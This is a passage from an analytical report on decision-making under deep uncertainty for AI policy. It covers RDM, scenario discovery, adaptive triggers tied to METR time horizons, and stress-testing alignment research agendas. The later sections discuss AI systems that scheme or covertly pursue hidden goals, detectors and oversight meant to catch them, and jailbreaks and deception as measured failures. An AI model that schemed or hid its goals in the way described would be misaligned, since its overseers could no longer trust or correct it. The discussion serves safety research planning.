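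**To frame the decision,** analysts and decision-makers fill in the four XLRM headings together. Robalino and Lempert compared four strategies: a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. They measured world economic output and greenhouse gas emissions in the middle of the century. The tax and the subsidy followed rules written in advance. For example, the tax rose every year but dropped back to its starting level in a recession.

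The analysts used an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow their own rules and affect one another. Here the actors were producers choosing between energy technologies, partly by asking others who had tried them. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts rejected combinations of inputs that could not reproduce the economic history of 1950 to 2000, then searched the rest for as varied a set as possible. The resulting 1,611 futures all matched the past, but their mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

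**Finding where a plan fails.** The tax alone and the tax combined with the subsidy did better throughout than doing nothing or the subsidy alone. Five of the 30 inputs were most closely tied to emissions. Four concerned how easily technologies spread, and one concerned the damage from climate change. The tax alone had lower regret than the combination only where technologies spread easily or the damage was small.

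The analysts **examined the trade-offs** by charting which strategy was better for each pair of probabilities, one for obstacles to new technology and one for severe damage. They didn't ask anyone for probabilities at the start, and readers could find their own beliefs on the chart. The combination was better over the larger area, and the loss from wrongly choosing it was fairly small, compared with a fairly large loss from wrongly choosing the tax alone.

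**Revise.** The analysts had examined only six of the 30 inputs closely, so they used a search program to vary the rest and look for futures that contradicted their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. In other studies, this step produces a new strategy, often with signposts and prepared responses, which analysts then run through the model.

RDM studies often count the futures in which an option's regret stays below a set limit, so the result doesn't depend only on the single worst case, as it does with minimax regret. With a limit of 40 points, C passes in all four of the law's scenarios. With D added to the list, C still passes in three, more than any other option.

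The main drawback is that someone has to build the model, and optimising over a detailed one can take weeks of computing. The result is also a set of charts and trade-offs, which a busy official may find harder to use than a single forecast.

### Describing the futures in which a plan fails

After thousands of runs, analysts know in which futures the plan failed, but a list of 200 failures is no use to a legislator. Scenario discovery turns the list into a short description, such as "the law fails if most gains come after training and the regulator is slow". Analysts usually do this with an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

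PRIM treats each uncertain input as a dimension of a space and each future as a point in it. It starts with a box containing every point, tries cutting a thin slice (often about 5 per cent of the points) off each end of each dimension, and makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest proportion of failures. It repeats this until the box is small. The "patient" in its name refers to the thin slices, which stop an early cut from removing too much. Analysts can then choose a box from the whole series.

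They judge a box by two measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of all failures that fall inside the box.
- **Density** is the share of futures inside the box that are failures.

Suppose the movable threshold fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. PRIM might produce these boxes, each lying inside the one above it:

| Conditions | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
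| Over 60% of gains come after training | 400 | 180 | 90% | 45% |
| The same, and the regulator takes over a year to act | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| The same, and rivals copy a leading model within six months | 50 | 48 | 24% | 96% |

The first box contains nearly every failure but also 220 futures in which the law works. The third contains almost only failures, but preparing for it alone would miss three-quarters of all failures. The second box is probably the most useful, because it is defined by just two conditions, which a legislator can remember, and the government can influence one of them. It leaves out 80 failures, so the analysts should run PRIM again on the 850 futures outside it.

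An 80 per cent density describes the futures the analysts chose to simulate, not the chance that the law will fail if those conditions arise. If they sampled delays of up to three years when real regulators seldom take more than 18 months, the density will overstate that chance. PRIM also draws boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so it describes some failures poorly. If the law fails whenever the sum of the regulator's delay and the speed of copying is too high, the failures have a diagonal boundary, and analysts may have to combine the two inputs into one before running the algorithm.

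Scenarios found this way have an advantage over workshop scenarios because they come from the plan's own failures and another team can reproduce them using the same model and data.

### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and works out how wrong it could be before an option became unacceptable. If *ũ* is the estimate and *U*(*h*, *ũ*) is the set of futures within a distance *h* of it, an option's robustness is the largest *h* for which every future in the set gives an acceptable result:

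*ĥ*(*a*) = max{ *h* : *R*(*a*, *u*) ≥ *t* for every *u* in *U*(*h*, *ũ*) }

Here *R*(*a*, *u*) is the result of option *a* in future *u*, and *t* is again the threshold. Suppose the drafters estimate that 30 per cent of gains come after training. If the fixed threshold is acceptable up to 45 per cent and the movable one up to 60 per cent, their robustness is 15 and 30 percentage points respectively.

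This method is quick and suits a planner with a decent estimate. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that it is maximin applied to the neighbourhood of a guess, and that under severe uncertainty the truth may be far from that guess. That objection seems right for AI. If the true figure is 90 per cent, it hardly matters which option has the larger margin around an estimate of 30 per cent. RDM, by contrast, examines the whole range from the start.

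### What modellers have done for AI

Most writing on this kind of modelling for AI policy only proposes it, but *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, uses RDM to examine how governments should treat automation. Sytsma distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over work from people, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already run. He simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for the two kinds across thousands of futures, which differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks depend on one another. He measured income growth, inequality, regret and how often each package met its goals.

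All the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. As the A–B–C table shows, this is the kind of result to look for, because it doesn't depend on one choice of goal. Whether a government should also encourage horizontal automation or hold it back depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help. Fewer combinations of technology and policy could reach higher growth targets. Sytsma suggests strong incentives for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation for a government that wants to keep growth at its historical rate while managing inequality.

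A government could not apply this directly because, as Sytsma acknowledges, telling the two kinds of automation apart in a firm or an industry requires better measures. He defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across scenarios, but that figure is a real probability only if the simulated futures are sampled in proportion to their likelihood. Otherwise it is a satisficing count expressed as a percentage. The study's main measures are growth and inequality, so a package could do well on them while making a dangerous AI accident more likely.

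*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses an agent-based model to find which taxes reach the income that AI creates. Much of that income is a fee paid to the AI's owners for its use, so the best choice of tax depends on where those owners are. In a country that hosts them, such as the United States, progressive and wealth taxes reach the fee. In a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom, the fee goes abroad, and taxes on companies, robots or computing largely miss it. Only a levy collected where the revenue arises works there.

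Wossnig used a Sobol analysis rather than RDM. It estimates how much of the variation in a result comes from each uncertain input. That tells a policymaker which inputs matter, whereas scenario discovery looks for the combinations that make a particular plan fail. For most of his results, he fixes the AI owners' fee at about an eighth of national output, which he calls conservative. In a separate experiment he lets it grow with automation to a quarter of output, or nearly half in the extreme, and foreign owners end up with almost all of the country's capital instead of about 70 per cent. An RDM study would vary the fee together with the other uncertain inputs.

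*To regulate or not* (2019) uses a simpler model of an AI race, in which developers can go faster by skipping safety checks, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out their gains. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) divides the possibilities in such a race into three regions. In one, safe development is best for society and developers choose it anyway. In another, the benefits of faster innovation outweigh the risk, and developers choose speed. Regulation is needed only in the region between them, where safety is best for society but developers choose speed. Punishing every unsafe developer can therefore do harm in some short races. A regulator who doesn't know which region applies could use such a model to compare how robust different penalties are across all three.

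The proposals are more ambitious. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) sketches a laboratory of simulated companies in which regulators could test combinations of rules and see which ones undermine each other. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends RDM because AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and barely cover what happens when prevention fails. It also proposes that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their planned responses to a shared set of scenarios in a registry run by a public authority. They could do this even if they disagreed about how likely a disaster is, and modellers could use the filings instead of guessing how each organisation would behave.

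*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that any broad set of AI scenarios will call for more capabilities than a government can afford. It recommends choosing those that are valuable in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the worst ones, and suggests RDM as one way to identify them. These two criteria can conflict, as satisficing and maximin can. Shared incident-reporting software might help in nine scenarios out of ten, while a means of shutting down data centres might help in only one. Planners would still have to decide how to divide the budget between them.

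Policy papers also use the vocabulary of these methods for their recommendations. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) offers 23 "low-regret" policies, and a Carnegie Endowment paper describes its guidance on AI and jobs as robust across scenarios. In everyday use, "low-regret" often means cheap and unlikely to do harm, but in the sense defined above, a cheap policy can have very high regret if a much better one was available. Before relying on either label, a reader should check which alternatives and scenarios it is based on.

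### Whether the model has to be trusted

An obvious objection to this approach is that nobody has a credible simulation of AI and society. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025), which argues for agent-based models of the harms from generative AI, reported no known examples at the time. It also explains that such models would be hard to trust because they are simplified, their data are uncertain, and nobody knows how adversaries will behave. The standard techniques for measuring uncertainty mostly capture the randomness built into a model and miss the possibility that its designers misunderstood the world.

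RAND analysts had this argument over combat simulations in 1982. Argentina had occupied the Falkland Islands, and a British task force needed two months to sail there. Analysts who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to use that time to predict the war. The colleagues declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insights from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

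Bankes, whose question about imperfect models helped to start RDM, answered it by distinguishing two kinds of model. The first combines everything known about a system and, once checked against reality, can be used in its place. The second, which he called exploratory, is used to work out what follows from many sets of assumptions without treating any set as correct. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) applies the same idea to AI rules and argues that simulations are valuable for revealing unintended consequences and adaptive responses. If a model shows that the movable threshold fails whenever most gains come after training and the regulator takes more than a year to act, legislators can use that finding without forecasting either condition.

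However, they do have to believe that those conditions lead to the failure. Running a model 10,000 times with different inputs does not correct a mistake in its structure, since every run contains it. The carbon tax study could at least discard futures that did not fit 50 years of economic data. *To regulate or not* gives the lack of data on an AI race as a reason for modelling one, which is reasonable, but the same lack means there is little evidence that could show the model to be wrong. Modellers can reduce the danger by building a version for each side's theory of AI progress and checking whether the same option is robust in both. If several think tanks instead adapted one shared model, they would probably all miss the same things.

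The failures that such a model finds are therefore more useful than the successes. Experts can examine a simulated failure step by step and decide whether it could happen. They cannot check a claim that a law succeeds in 95 per cent of futures in the same way, because the law may fail in futures that the model cannot produce.

### The case for rough probabilities

Those in the opposing school would have the drafters estimate the probabilities, however roughly, and choose the option with the highest expected utility (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability). They have a strong argument against option C, the choice under minimax regret. Choosing between A and B by coin toss gives expected scores of 60, 25, 67.5 and 57.5 in the four scenarios, while C scores 60, 25, 60 and 50. The coin toss is as good as C in two scenarios and better in the other two. So whatever probabilities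 the drafters assign to the scenarios, A or B has an expected score at least as high as C's.

Someone who still prefers C can reply that the country gets one law, not an average of two. If progress stalls, the coin produces a score of 10 or 40, while C guarantees 25. The strength of this reply depends on what the scores mean. If they already include everything the drafters care about, including their dislike of very bad results, the critic is right and C is a mistake. If any result below 50 is equally useless, the true values are ones and zeros, and C also has the highest expected utility when the scenarios are equally likely. The drafters need to settle what the scores mean before they argue about decision rules.

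The critic also argues that people who refuse to give probabilities use them anyway, as workshop groups do when they count marks. Similarly, an analyst who simulates regulatory delays of no more than three years treats longer delays as impossible.

Rough probabilities can also be enough. Suppose the first two scenarios are equally likely, and so are the last two. If *p* is the chance that one of the first two happens, A's expected score is 35 + 30*p* and B's is 90 − 70*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 55 per cent, and B's is higher when *p* is lower. Someone who puts *p* at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 can therefore both vote for B without settling their disagreement. Robalino and Lempert's chart did the same for the carbon tax, so the two schools differ less than their arguments suggest. In RDM, people consider probabilities at the end, when they can see which ones would change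 the decision.

Waiting to estimate *p* has a political advantage, because when a policy rests on a published forecast, its opponents can easily attack the forecast without discussing the policy. Waiting also saves effort when the options differ so much that any believable probability gives the same answer. But sometimes the drafters' estimates fall on both sides of the tipping point. If one drafter puts *p* at 30 per cent and another at 70, they will get different answers when they calculate expected utility, and the calculation won't settle which option the group should choose. They could pay for research on how much progress comes after training, look for a better option than A, B or C, or pass a law that can change when the answer becomes clearer.

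## Revising a plan so that it can change course

None of the options for the imaginary AI law scores 50 or more in all four scenarios. If drafters knew which scenario they were in, they would use the fixed threshold while training runs kept growing, the voluntary code if progress stalled, and duties tied to measured abilities in the other two scenarios. The law would then never score below 85. No real law could do that well, because officials need time to recognise the scenario and change the rules. If the law spent half its life under the fixed threshold before switching to ability-based duties, it would average 67.5 where gains come after training and 57.5 where small firms copy leading models. Both averages are above 50, but they are meaningful only if the country can recover from the years under the fixed threshold.

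An adaptive plan starts with what most of the futures require, such as good tests for dangerous abilities. The planners also keep other options open, for example by giving the regulator a reserve power. Finally, for each signpost they set a trigger, which is the value at which an agreed action is due.

### When a policy stops meeting its goal

Dutch water planners face a similar problem but have more time to solve it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for the Rhine Delta, where the sea could rise by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100. The method combines assumption-based planning like Dewar's with maps of which actions could follow others.

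Its central idea is the adaptation tipping point, meaning the conditions under which an action no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date when this happens, the action's "sell-by date", differs between scenarios. The Dutch plan would succeed if there were no floods for 100 years, water ran short no more than once a decade, and nature was not harmed. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing policy would be good enough for about 30 years, and that improving it would add about ten years.

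If forecasts change often, it is useful to ask under what conditions a policy fails before asking when it will fail. When the AI Futures Project revises its timelines, the likely date of failure for the fixed computation threshold changes, but the condition that makes it fail stays the same.

Once planners have a sell-by date for each action, they drop the ineffective actions and join the rest into pathways, in which a new action begins when the previous one no longer meets the goal. Haasnoot and colleagues draw the pathways like a metro map, with a terminal where an action stops being adequate and transfer stations to the actions still available. They suggest choosing two to four pathways that suit people with different views, then adding signposts, triggers and prepared responses. The finished plan must specify which actions to take now and which can wait.

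A map also shows which later transfers an early choice would rule out. The land around the IJsselmeer, the delta's main freshwater reservoir, needs protection as the sea rises. The government could let the lake rise too and build higher dikes, or hold it at its present level with very large pumps. If it chose the pumps for flood protection, it could no longer raise the lake to store extra water for droughts.

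A map for the imaginary AI law might contain these transfers:

| Rule in force | It stops meeting the goal when | Transfer to | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed computation threshold | A model trained below it does as well on the danger tests as those above it | Duties tied to measured abilities | Working tests and a reserve power in the law |
| Duties tied to measured abilities | Testing costs a firm of under 50 people more than 5 per cent of its budget | Tests that the regulator pays for | Laboratories and a budget |
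| Either | Progress stalls and checks find nothing for three years | A voluntary code | A clause that lets the duties lapse |

Haasnoot and colleagues describe the Rhine case as a first, tentative test with many simplifications. For instance, they assumed that the climate and the economy would change linearly. They also say that an estimate of when a tipping point will occur only has to be roughly right, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. A planner with decades of warning can tolerate an error of ten years, but in AI policy an error of a few months could make the response too late.

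### How early to set the trigger

A trigger is early enough only if:

warning time > time to detect + time to decide + time to implement

Suppose, purely as an invention, that AI systems become dangerous when their task horizon, METR's measure of task length at 50 per cent success, reaches 64 hours. The drafters set the trigger at 16 hours. If *D* is the dangerous horizon, *T* the trigger and *d* the time the horizon takes to double, the warning time is:

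*W* = *d* × log₂(*D* / *T*)

Going from 16 hours to 64 takes two doublings, so the government has eight months to act if the horizon doubles every four months, and 14 if it doubles every seven. Suppose the government needs one month to detect that a model has crossed the trigger, five to decide on a rule and six to put it into force. Those 12 months are short enough if the horizon doubles every seven months. If it doubles every four, the rule takes effect four months late, when the horizon has reached 128 hours.

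| Horizon doubles every | Warning from a 16-hour trigger | Warning from an 8-hour trigger | Highest trigger that gives 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5.8 months | 8.8 months | 3.7 hours |
| 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 8 hours |
| 7 months | 14 months | 21 months | 19.5 hours |

If the doubling time is four months, setting the trigger at 8 hours gives exactly 12 months, which is just enough if there are no delays. A prudent drafter would set the trigger lower or shorten the response.

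The 89-day figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which measured the trend since 2024. For the period since 2019, METR found a doubling time of about 196 days, or six and a half months. The UK's AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's horizons at 80 per cent success. A drafter who assumed a seven-month doubling time and set the trigger at 19.5 hours would get less than seven months of warning if the horizon doubled every four months.

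METR warned in May 2026 that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, its horizon must be longer than those tasks, but the test can't show how much longer. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only report a horizon of at least 16 hours. In March, METR had also corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, or 1.3 months of warning if horizons double every four months.

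The drafters' trigger would therefore have been met already, and their danger level is beyond the range anyone can yet measure. If they trust the 64-hour figure, they should start work on the rule immediately and pay for longer test tasks in the meantime. They must also specify the success rate in the law, because the measured horizon depends on it. In May 2026, the longest horizon measured at 80 per cent success was about three hours, more than two doublings below the figure for 50 per cent.

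It may be easier to shorten the response than to lengthen the warning. If the legislature passes the rule in advance, to take effect when a model crosses the trigger, it avoids most of the five months spent deciding. The other seven months of the response fit within the eight months of warning. The regulator could save more time by training inspectors early, or by testing models while developers are still using them only in-house. A serious accident is a poor signpost because such accidents are rare and the first one may be the disaster the law was meant to prevent.

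If the response still takes longer than the shortest believable warning, it is one of Dewar's actions that can't wait.

### Two proposals for keeping options open

Two proposals from April 2026 try to prepare governments for advanced AI without assuming when it will arrive. The first, *Radical Optionality* by Winter and Bullock, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building up government before regulating heavily. The first step would be to give the government more information. AI developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to the government, outside auditors would check compliance, and the law would protect employees who warn officials about serious risks. An agency would define which models the rules cover, since it can update a definition faster than a legislature can.

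Winter and Bullock also want governments to fund model testing, help companies protect their models from theft, and hire more experts than today's rules require. A reserve corps from private companies could advise in an emergency. They would spend almost without limit on these measures. Even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted is worthwhile, they argue, if it has a 5 per cent chance of improving a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution. That argument would justify nearly any programme, so a government can't use it to decide which to start first. Governments still have to choose, because experts and legislators' time are scarce even when money is plentiful.

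The essay names two futures in which the strategy falls short. Most of the preparation is redundant if progress stalls, and it is not enough if transformative AI is imminent and the dangers are already severe, because governments then need actual rules. Governments might also never adopt those rules. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023, and argue from this against overriding state AI laws in haste. The same figure is an equally good reason to doubt that Congress would act quickly once the reports became alarming. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules that take effect at a trigger, but they do not specify one, so an official following the strategy could collect reports for years without knowing when to act.

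The strategy also leaves out wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. This is reasonable, but it weakens the strategy in a future with only a few weeks of warning.

The second proposal is about war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of getting there first, but they don't propose slowing AI down. The United States would make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change.

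The name comes from nuclear strategy. In RAND's 2026 podcast interview *AGI Rideout*, Mueller recalls that many people in the 1950s feared a surprise nuclear attack. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had arsenals that could survive one, so neither had to decide everything in the first minutes of a crisis. Frelinger calls time an asset. Similarly, an American president who was confident that the country could absorb a Chinese lead in AI would have less reason to attack to prevent it.

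This strategy works only if a country can survive its rival reaching AGI first. If the first country to reach AGI could disarm its rival within weeks, the strategy would fail. Frelinger and Mueller expect a longer and more uneven transition, which is plausible, but the whole strategy depends on it. The strategy would help less in a disaster caused by an AI system that nobody controlled, since their main concern is conflict between states. It could also backfire if China took America's new defences for preparations to attack. Because they think governments have little influence over the speed of AI progress, they offer no plan for a future in which slowing down is both possible and necessary.

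Work on resilience is still worth starting early because it doesn't need to wait for a trigger. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience becomes more valuable as AI accidents become more severe and spread more easily. He compares four futures between abundance and catastrophe. All four assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, so the comparison doesn't show how valuable resilience would be if progress stalled.

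### Delay, broken triggers and options that expire

People who dislike a rule can use an adaptive plan as a respectable reason to postpone it. A minister can promise to act when the evidence is clear, spend nothing on getting ready, and call the result flexible. A simple check is to look at what the government is spending on the plan this year. If the danger tests have no budget and nobody has drafted the reserve power, the government is only delaying.

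Even a properly prepared trigger may not lead to action. When the legislature sets it, any losses are in the future and may never happen, but once a model crosses it, specific companies face losses and will fight the rule. They could fairly point out that METR has revised its figures before and distrusts its own measurements above 16 hours. Developers that set their own triggers can avoid acting even more easily, because they can rewrite the triggers.

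The drafters can make this harder by settling the likely disputes beforehand. For example, the law could provide that a reading of "at least 16 hours" counts as 16, and that the rule takes effect unless the legislature votes to stop it. Such provisions lead to more false alarms. If the horizon doubles every seven months, an 8-hour trigger brings the rule into force nine months before the danger arrives, and small firms pay for tests they didn't yet need. That seems acceptable if it prevents an irreversible harm, but it would not be if systems with a 64-hour horizon proved harmless.

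Options can also disappear while planners wait. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. According to Winter and Bullock, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months, and none of them objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A later president can undo a capacity created without Congress, so it may not last until the country needs it.

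An agreement between rival states to hold back from AGI may instead expire because, as AGI approaches, too little time is left to punish cheating. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds this using a game-theoretic model in which each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry, then chooses repeatedly whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. Suppose a state gains 10 points by cheating and loses one for each month it is punished. Two years before AGI, a state that expects its rival to catch it immediately stands to lose 24 points, so it complies. With six months left, it would lose only six, so it cheats, even though inspectors would catch it just as quickly.

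RAND finds that, shortly before AGI, the only measures that may still deter cheating are those that link a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand, and it recommends developing them early. A state also has to know what its own companies are doing before it can prove to a rival that it is complying. This requires registries of computing power, audits and incident reports, which a government can't set up in the last six months before AGI. If it waits to start on them until it has decided whether it wants an agreement, it may be too late to reach one.

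## Testing alignment research agendas against short timelines and hard alignment

Like treaty negotiators, alignment researchers don't know whether they have enough time for work that takes years. They also don't know how difficult the work is. If alignment is tractable, developers can make advanced AI systems pursue the intended goals by improving present methods and using them carefully. If it is hard, they need far more than that. Combining short or long timelines with tractable or hard alignment gives four scenarios in which to test a research agenda.

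Short timelines and hard alignment are easy to confuse, because everything looks harder with less time. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* separates the "problem profile" from the "competence profile". The problem profile is the set of technical facts that nobody can choose, such as which kinds of training make AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue hidden goals. The competence profile is the range of such facts that a civilisation could cope with. More time improves competence but doesn't change the problem, so "hard" should describe the methods needed, not the chance of finishing on time. Anthropic's 2023 optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases differed only in difficulty.

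Suppose "short" means that AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2028, and "long" means that they do so after 2035. Four agendas make up much of the field:

- **Interpretability** studies a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does.
- **Scalable oversight** looks for ways to supervise work that people can't check unaided, for example by having AI systems debate it or by splitting it into smaller tasks.
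- **Automated alignment research** gives the research itself to AI systems.
- **Foundational theory** seeks a mathematical account of goals and learning that would support guarantees about systems nobody has built yet.

| Agenda | What it must deliver | By when | Load-bearing assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A detector for hidden goals | Before developers rely on AI systems for safety research | Hidden goals leave traces that people can decode |
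| Scalable oversight | Reliable feedback on work where human judgement goes wrong | Before developers train AI systems to do such work | People can break the work into parts they can check |
| Automated research | Sound methods for aligning the next generation of AI | Before developers train that generation | The AI researchers are not scheming, and someone can recognise good work |
| Foundational theory | Results that apply to the systems developers actually build | Early enough to influence their design | The theory fits future AI, and there is time to finish it |

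An agenda passes in a scenario if it gives developers a way to make their next system safe by its deadline. The marks below are judgements.

| | Short, tractable | Short, hard | Long, tractable | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | **Modify.** Use partial results as one check among several. | **Will not work.** Partial results can't rule out a capable schemer. | **Robust.** Researchers can test detectors on several generations of models. | **Modify.** Rebuild the detectors whenever AI designs change. |
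| Scalable oversight | **Modify.** Limit it to work that people can nearly check. | **Will not work.** Its main problems are still open. | **Robust.** Researchers can compare methods before they need them. | **Modify.** Find a way to combine uncertain evidence. |
| Automated research | **Robust.** AI systems can already reduce failures that people can measure. | **Will not work.** Nobody can tell whether the research is right. | **Robust.** The same methods work, with more time for checks. | **Modify.** Wait for better oversight before trusting the results. |
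| Foundational theory | **Will not work.** It comes too late, but little is lost. | **Will not work.** It comes too late, when it is needed most. | **Modify.** Use it to check simpler methods. | **Modify.** Turn theorems into methods for real systems. |

Theory may have the most to offer if alignment is hard and there is time, because guarantees would matter most in that case. A manager who counted "robust" marks would cut theory first, because it has none, but the field has reason to keep some people working on it even if most institutes shouldn't do so.

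### Plans that name their assumptions

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research published a plan for short timelines in January 2025. He imagined a company that expected to build an AI system by 2027 that could replace a top researcher, and that would accept a delay of no more than three months. He assumed no major breakthroughs in alignment. At a minimum, the company would have to keep its models from being stolen and ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly was not successfully scheming. That AI might then do safety research in under a year that would take humans 100 years.

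The plan therefore depends on automation. Its top layer covers monitoring, security, tests, the study of scheming, and keeping models' reasoning in text that people can read. Interpretability and scalable oversight are in the second layer because Hobbhahn thinks it is too risky to rely on working out the fundamentals first. The plan ends at roughly human-level AI and leaves the harder problem for that AI to solve.

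One critic pointed out that Hobbhahn assumes governments will not react in time, so he omits work that could make the US government more likely to step in, or more likely to do something useful if it did. Another noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1's release. If that gap held, a company that solved alignment might have nine weeks before someone else built an unsafe system, and more alignment research would not prevent that.

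A third critic objected to Hobbhahn's claim that leaving out any part of the top layer would very likely lead to catastrophe. Hobbhahn conceded that he meant the risk would be higher than he was willing to take. This weaker claim makes the plan easier to use, because a company that can't carry out every part can rank the parts by how much risk each removes.

Also in 2025, Joshua Clymer wrote a plan for a hypothetical developer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) drew on this plan, among others, for a general outline of automated alignment. In the outline, each generation of AI helps to produce the evidence that the next is safe. The outline depends on the first generation not scheming, each step up in ability being small, and every handover going well.

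*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach and is unusually clear about what follows from each assumption.

| Assumption | Consequence for the research |
|---|---|
| AI development continues within the current paradigm | Work on methods that fit the way developers train models now |
| Nothing fundamental limits AI to human ability | Use AI to help supervise AI |
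| Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Prefer "anytime" methods, which developers can apply at short notice |
| Automated research could speed itself up | Be ready to give AI systems some of the safety work |
| Abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort | Test the approach as abilities grow, and leave much more capable systems for later |

The last two assumptions are hard to combine. Abilities could grow smoothly with research effort and still rise sharply in calendar time if AI systems did the research. If a gain that used to take a year took three weeks, a two-month safety test would finish after the company had moved on to a more capable system. Filan raised this difficulty with one of the paper's co-authors in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*.

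Albanie also told Filan that DeepMind keeps a varied portfolio because timelines are uncertain, even though some of it would make little sense if timelines turn out to be very short. He thinks the company will very likely revise the plan within its five-year horizon. The assumption about the current paradigm would still hold if something replaced transformers, the standard design for today's language models, but not if AI were built from uploaded human brains.

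DeepMind's approach mostly fits the half of the grid where alignment is tractable. It covers AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work. Shah and colleagues say that more theoretical approaches could give stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time. One critic wants DeepMind to tell its leaders plainly that it has no roadmap for misaligned superintelligence. That would be useful, because readers of the plan could otherwise think DeepMind had already solved the problem.

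*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* credits DeepMind for having a second line of defence, meant to limit the damage if training produces a misaligned model. It recommends the same kind of backup within each part of the plan. For example, the oversight team would have a second method ready in case AI debates reward persuasive answers over true ones.

### The AI 2040 roadmap

The time available for the same research varies widely across Greenblatt's Plans A to D, which require different amounts of political will. Governments slow AI development for years under Plan A, while under Plan D a safety team may be unable to stop its own company from training more capable systems.

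Greenblatt and Larsen wrote the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* mainly for Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to 12 months and is willing to spend several of those months on safety. One of the scenario's writers confirms in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* that the roadmap assumes much less lead time than Plan A does.

The company first prepares, then uses AI systems to speed up its safety research. It stops making them generally more capable once they could take over that research completely. It spends most of its remaining lead finding out whether it can trust them to do so. The roadmap also describes how to change course if events don't match its main case:

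| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Its lead is large | Pauses earlier |
| China's progress depends mainly on leaked American work | Slows to China's pace, which costs it little of its lead |
| Its safeguards start to fail before AI can take over safety research | Might pause early, though the writers would accept some extra risk to save time for later |
| Its tests of alignment do not work | Moves to methods it has independent reason to trust, such as keeping AI reasoning readable |
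| It catches an AI system scheming | Reconsiders how it is using the system, informs the public, keeps records that outsiders can verify, and argues for Plan A |

This is closer to a stress-tested plan than the others, although few of its signposts have numerical triggers. It also acknowledges that if a test fails but appears to work, the company has no reason to change course.

The roadmap gives a rough idea of how much research a pause could buy. Greenblatt expects AI to speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety work is harder to check. In one of his estimates, he assumes

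*s* = *r*^0.6

where *r* is the speed-up of AI research labour and *s* the speed-up of safety research. When AI makes the company's research labour three times as fast, safety research goes 1.9 times as fast. At 15 times, it goes 5.1 times as fast. A six-month pause at that level would yield about two and a half years' worth of safety research. That could be enough to finish and test methods that nearly work already, but it is very little if alignment needs a new science. Greenblatt and Larsen themselves call takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of this plan, and describe the roadmap as a very rough draft.

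### Automated research on failures people can measure

All these plans expect AI systems to do a large share of the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 can do such research. They chose ten failures with public tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

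Five AI researchers worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

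closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

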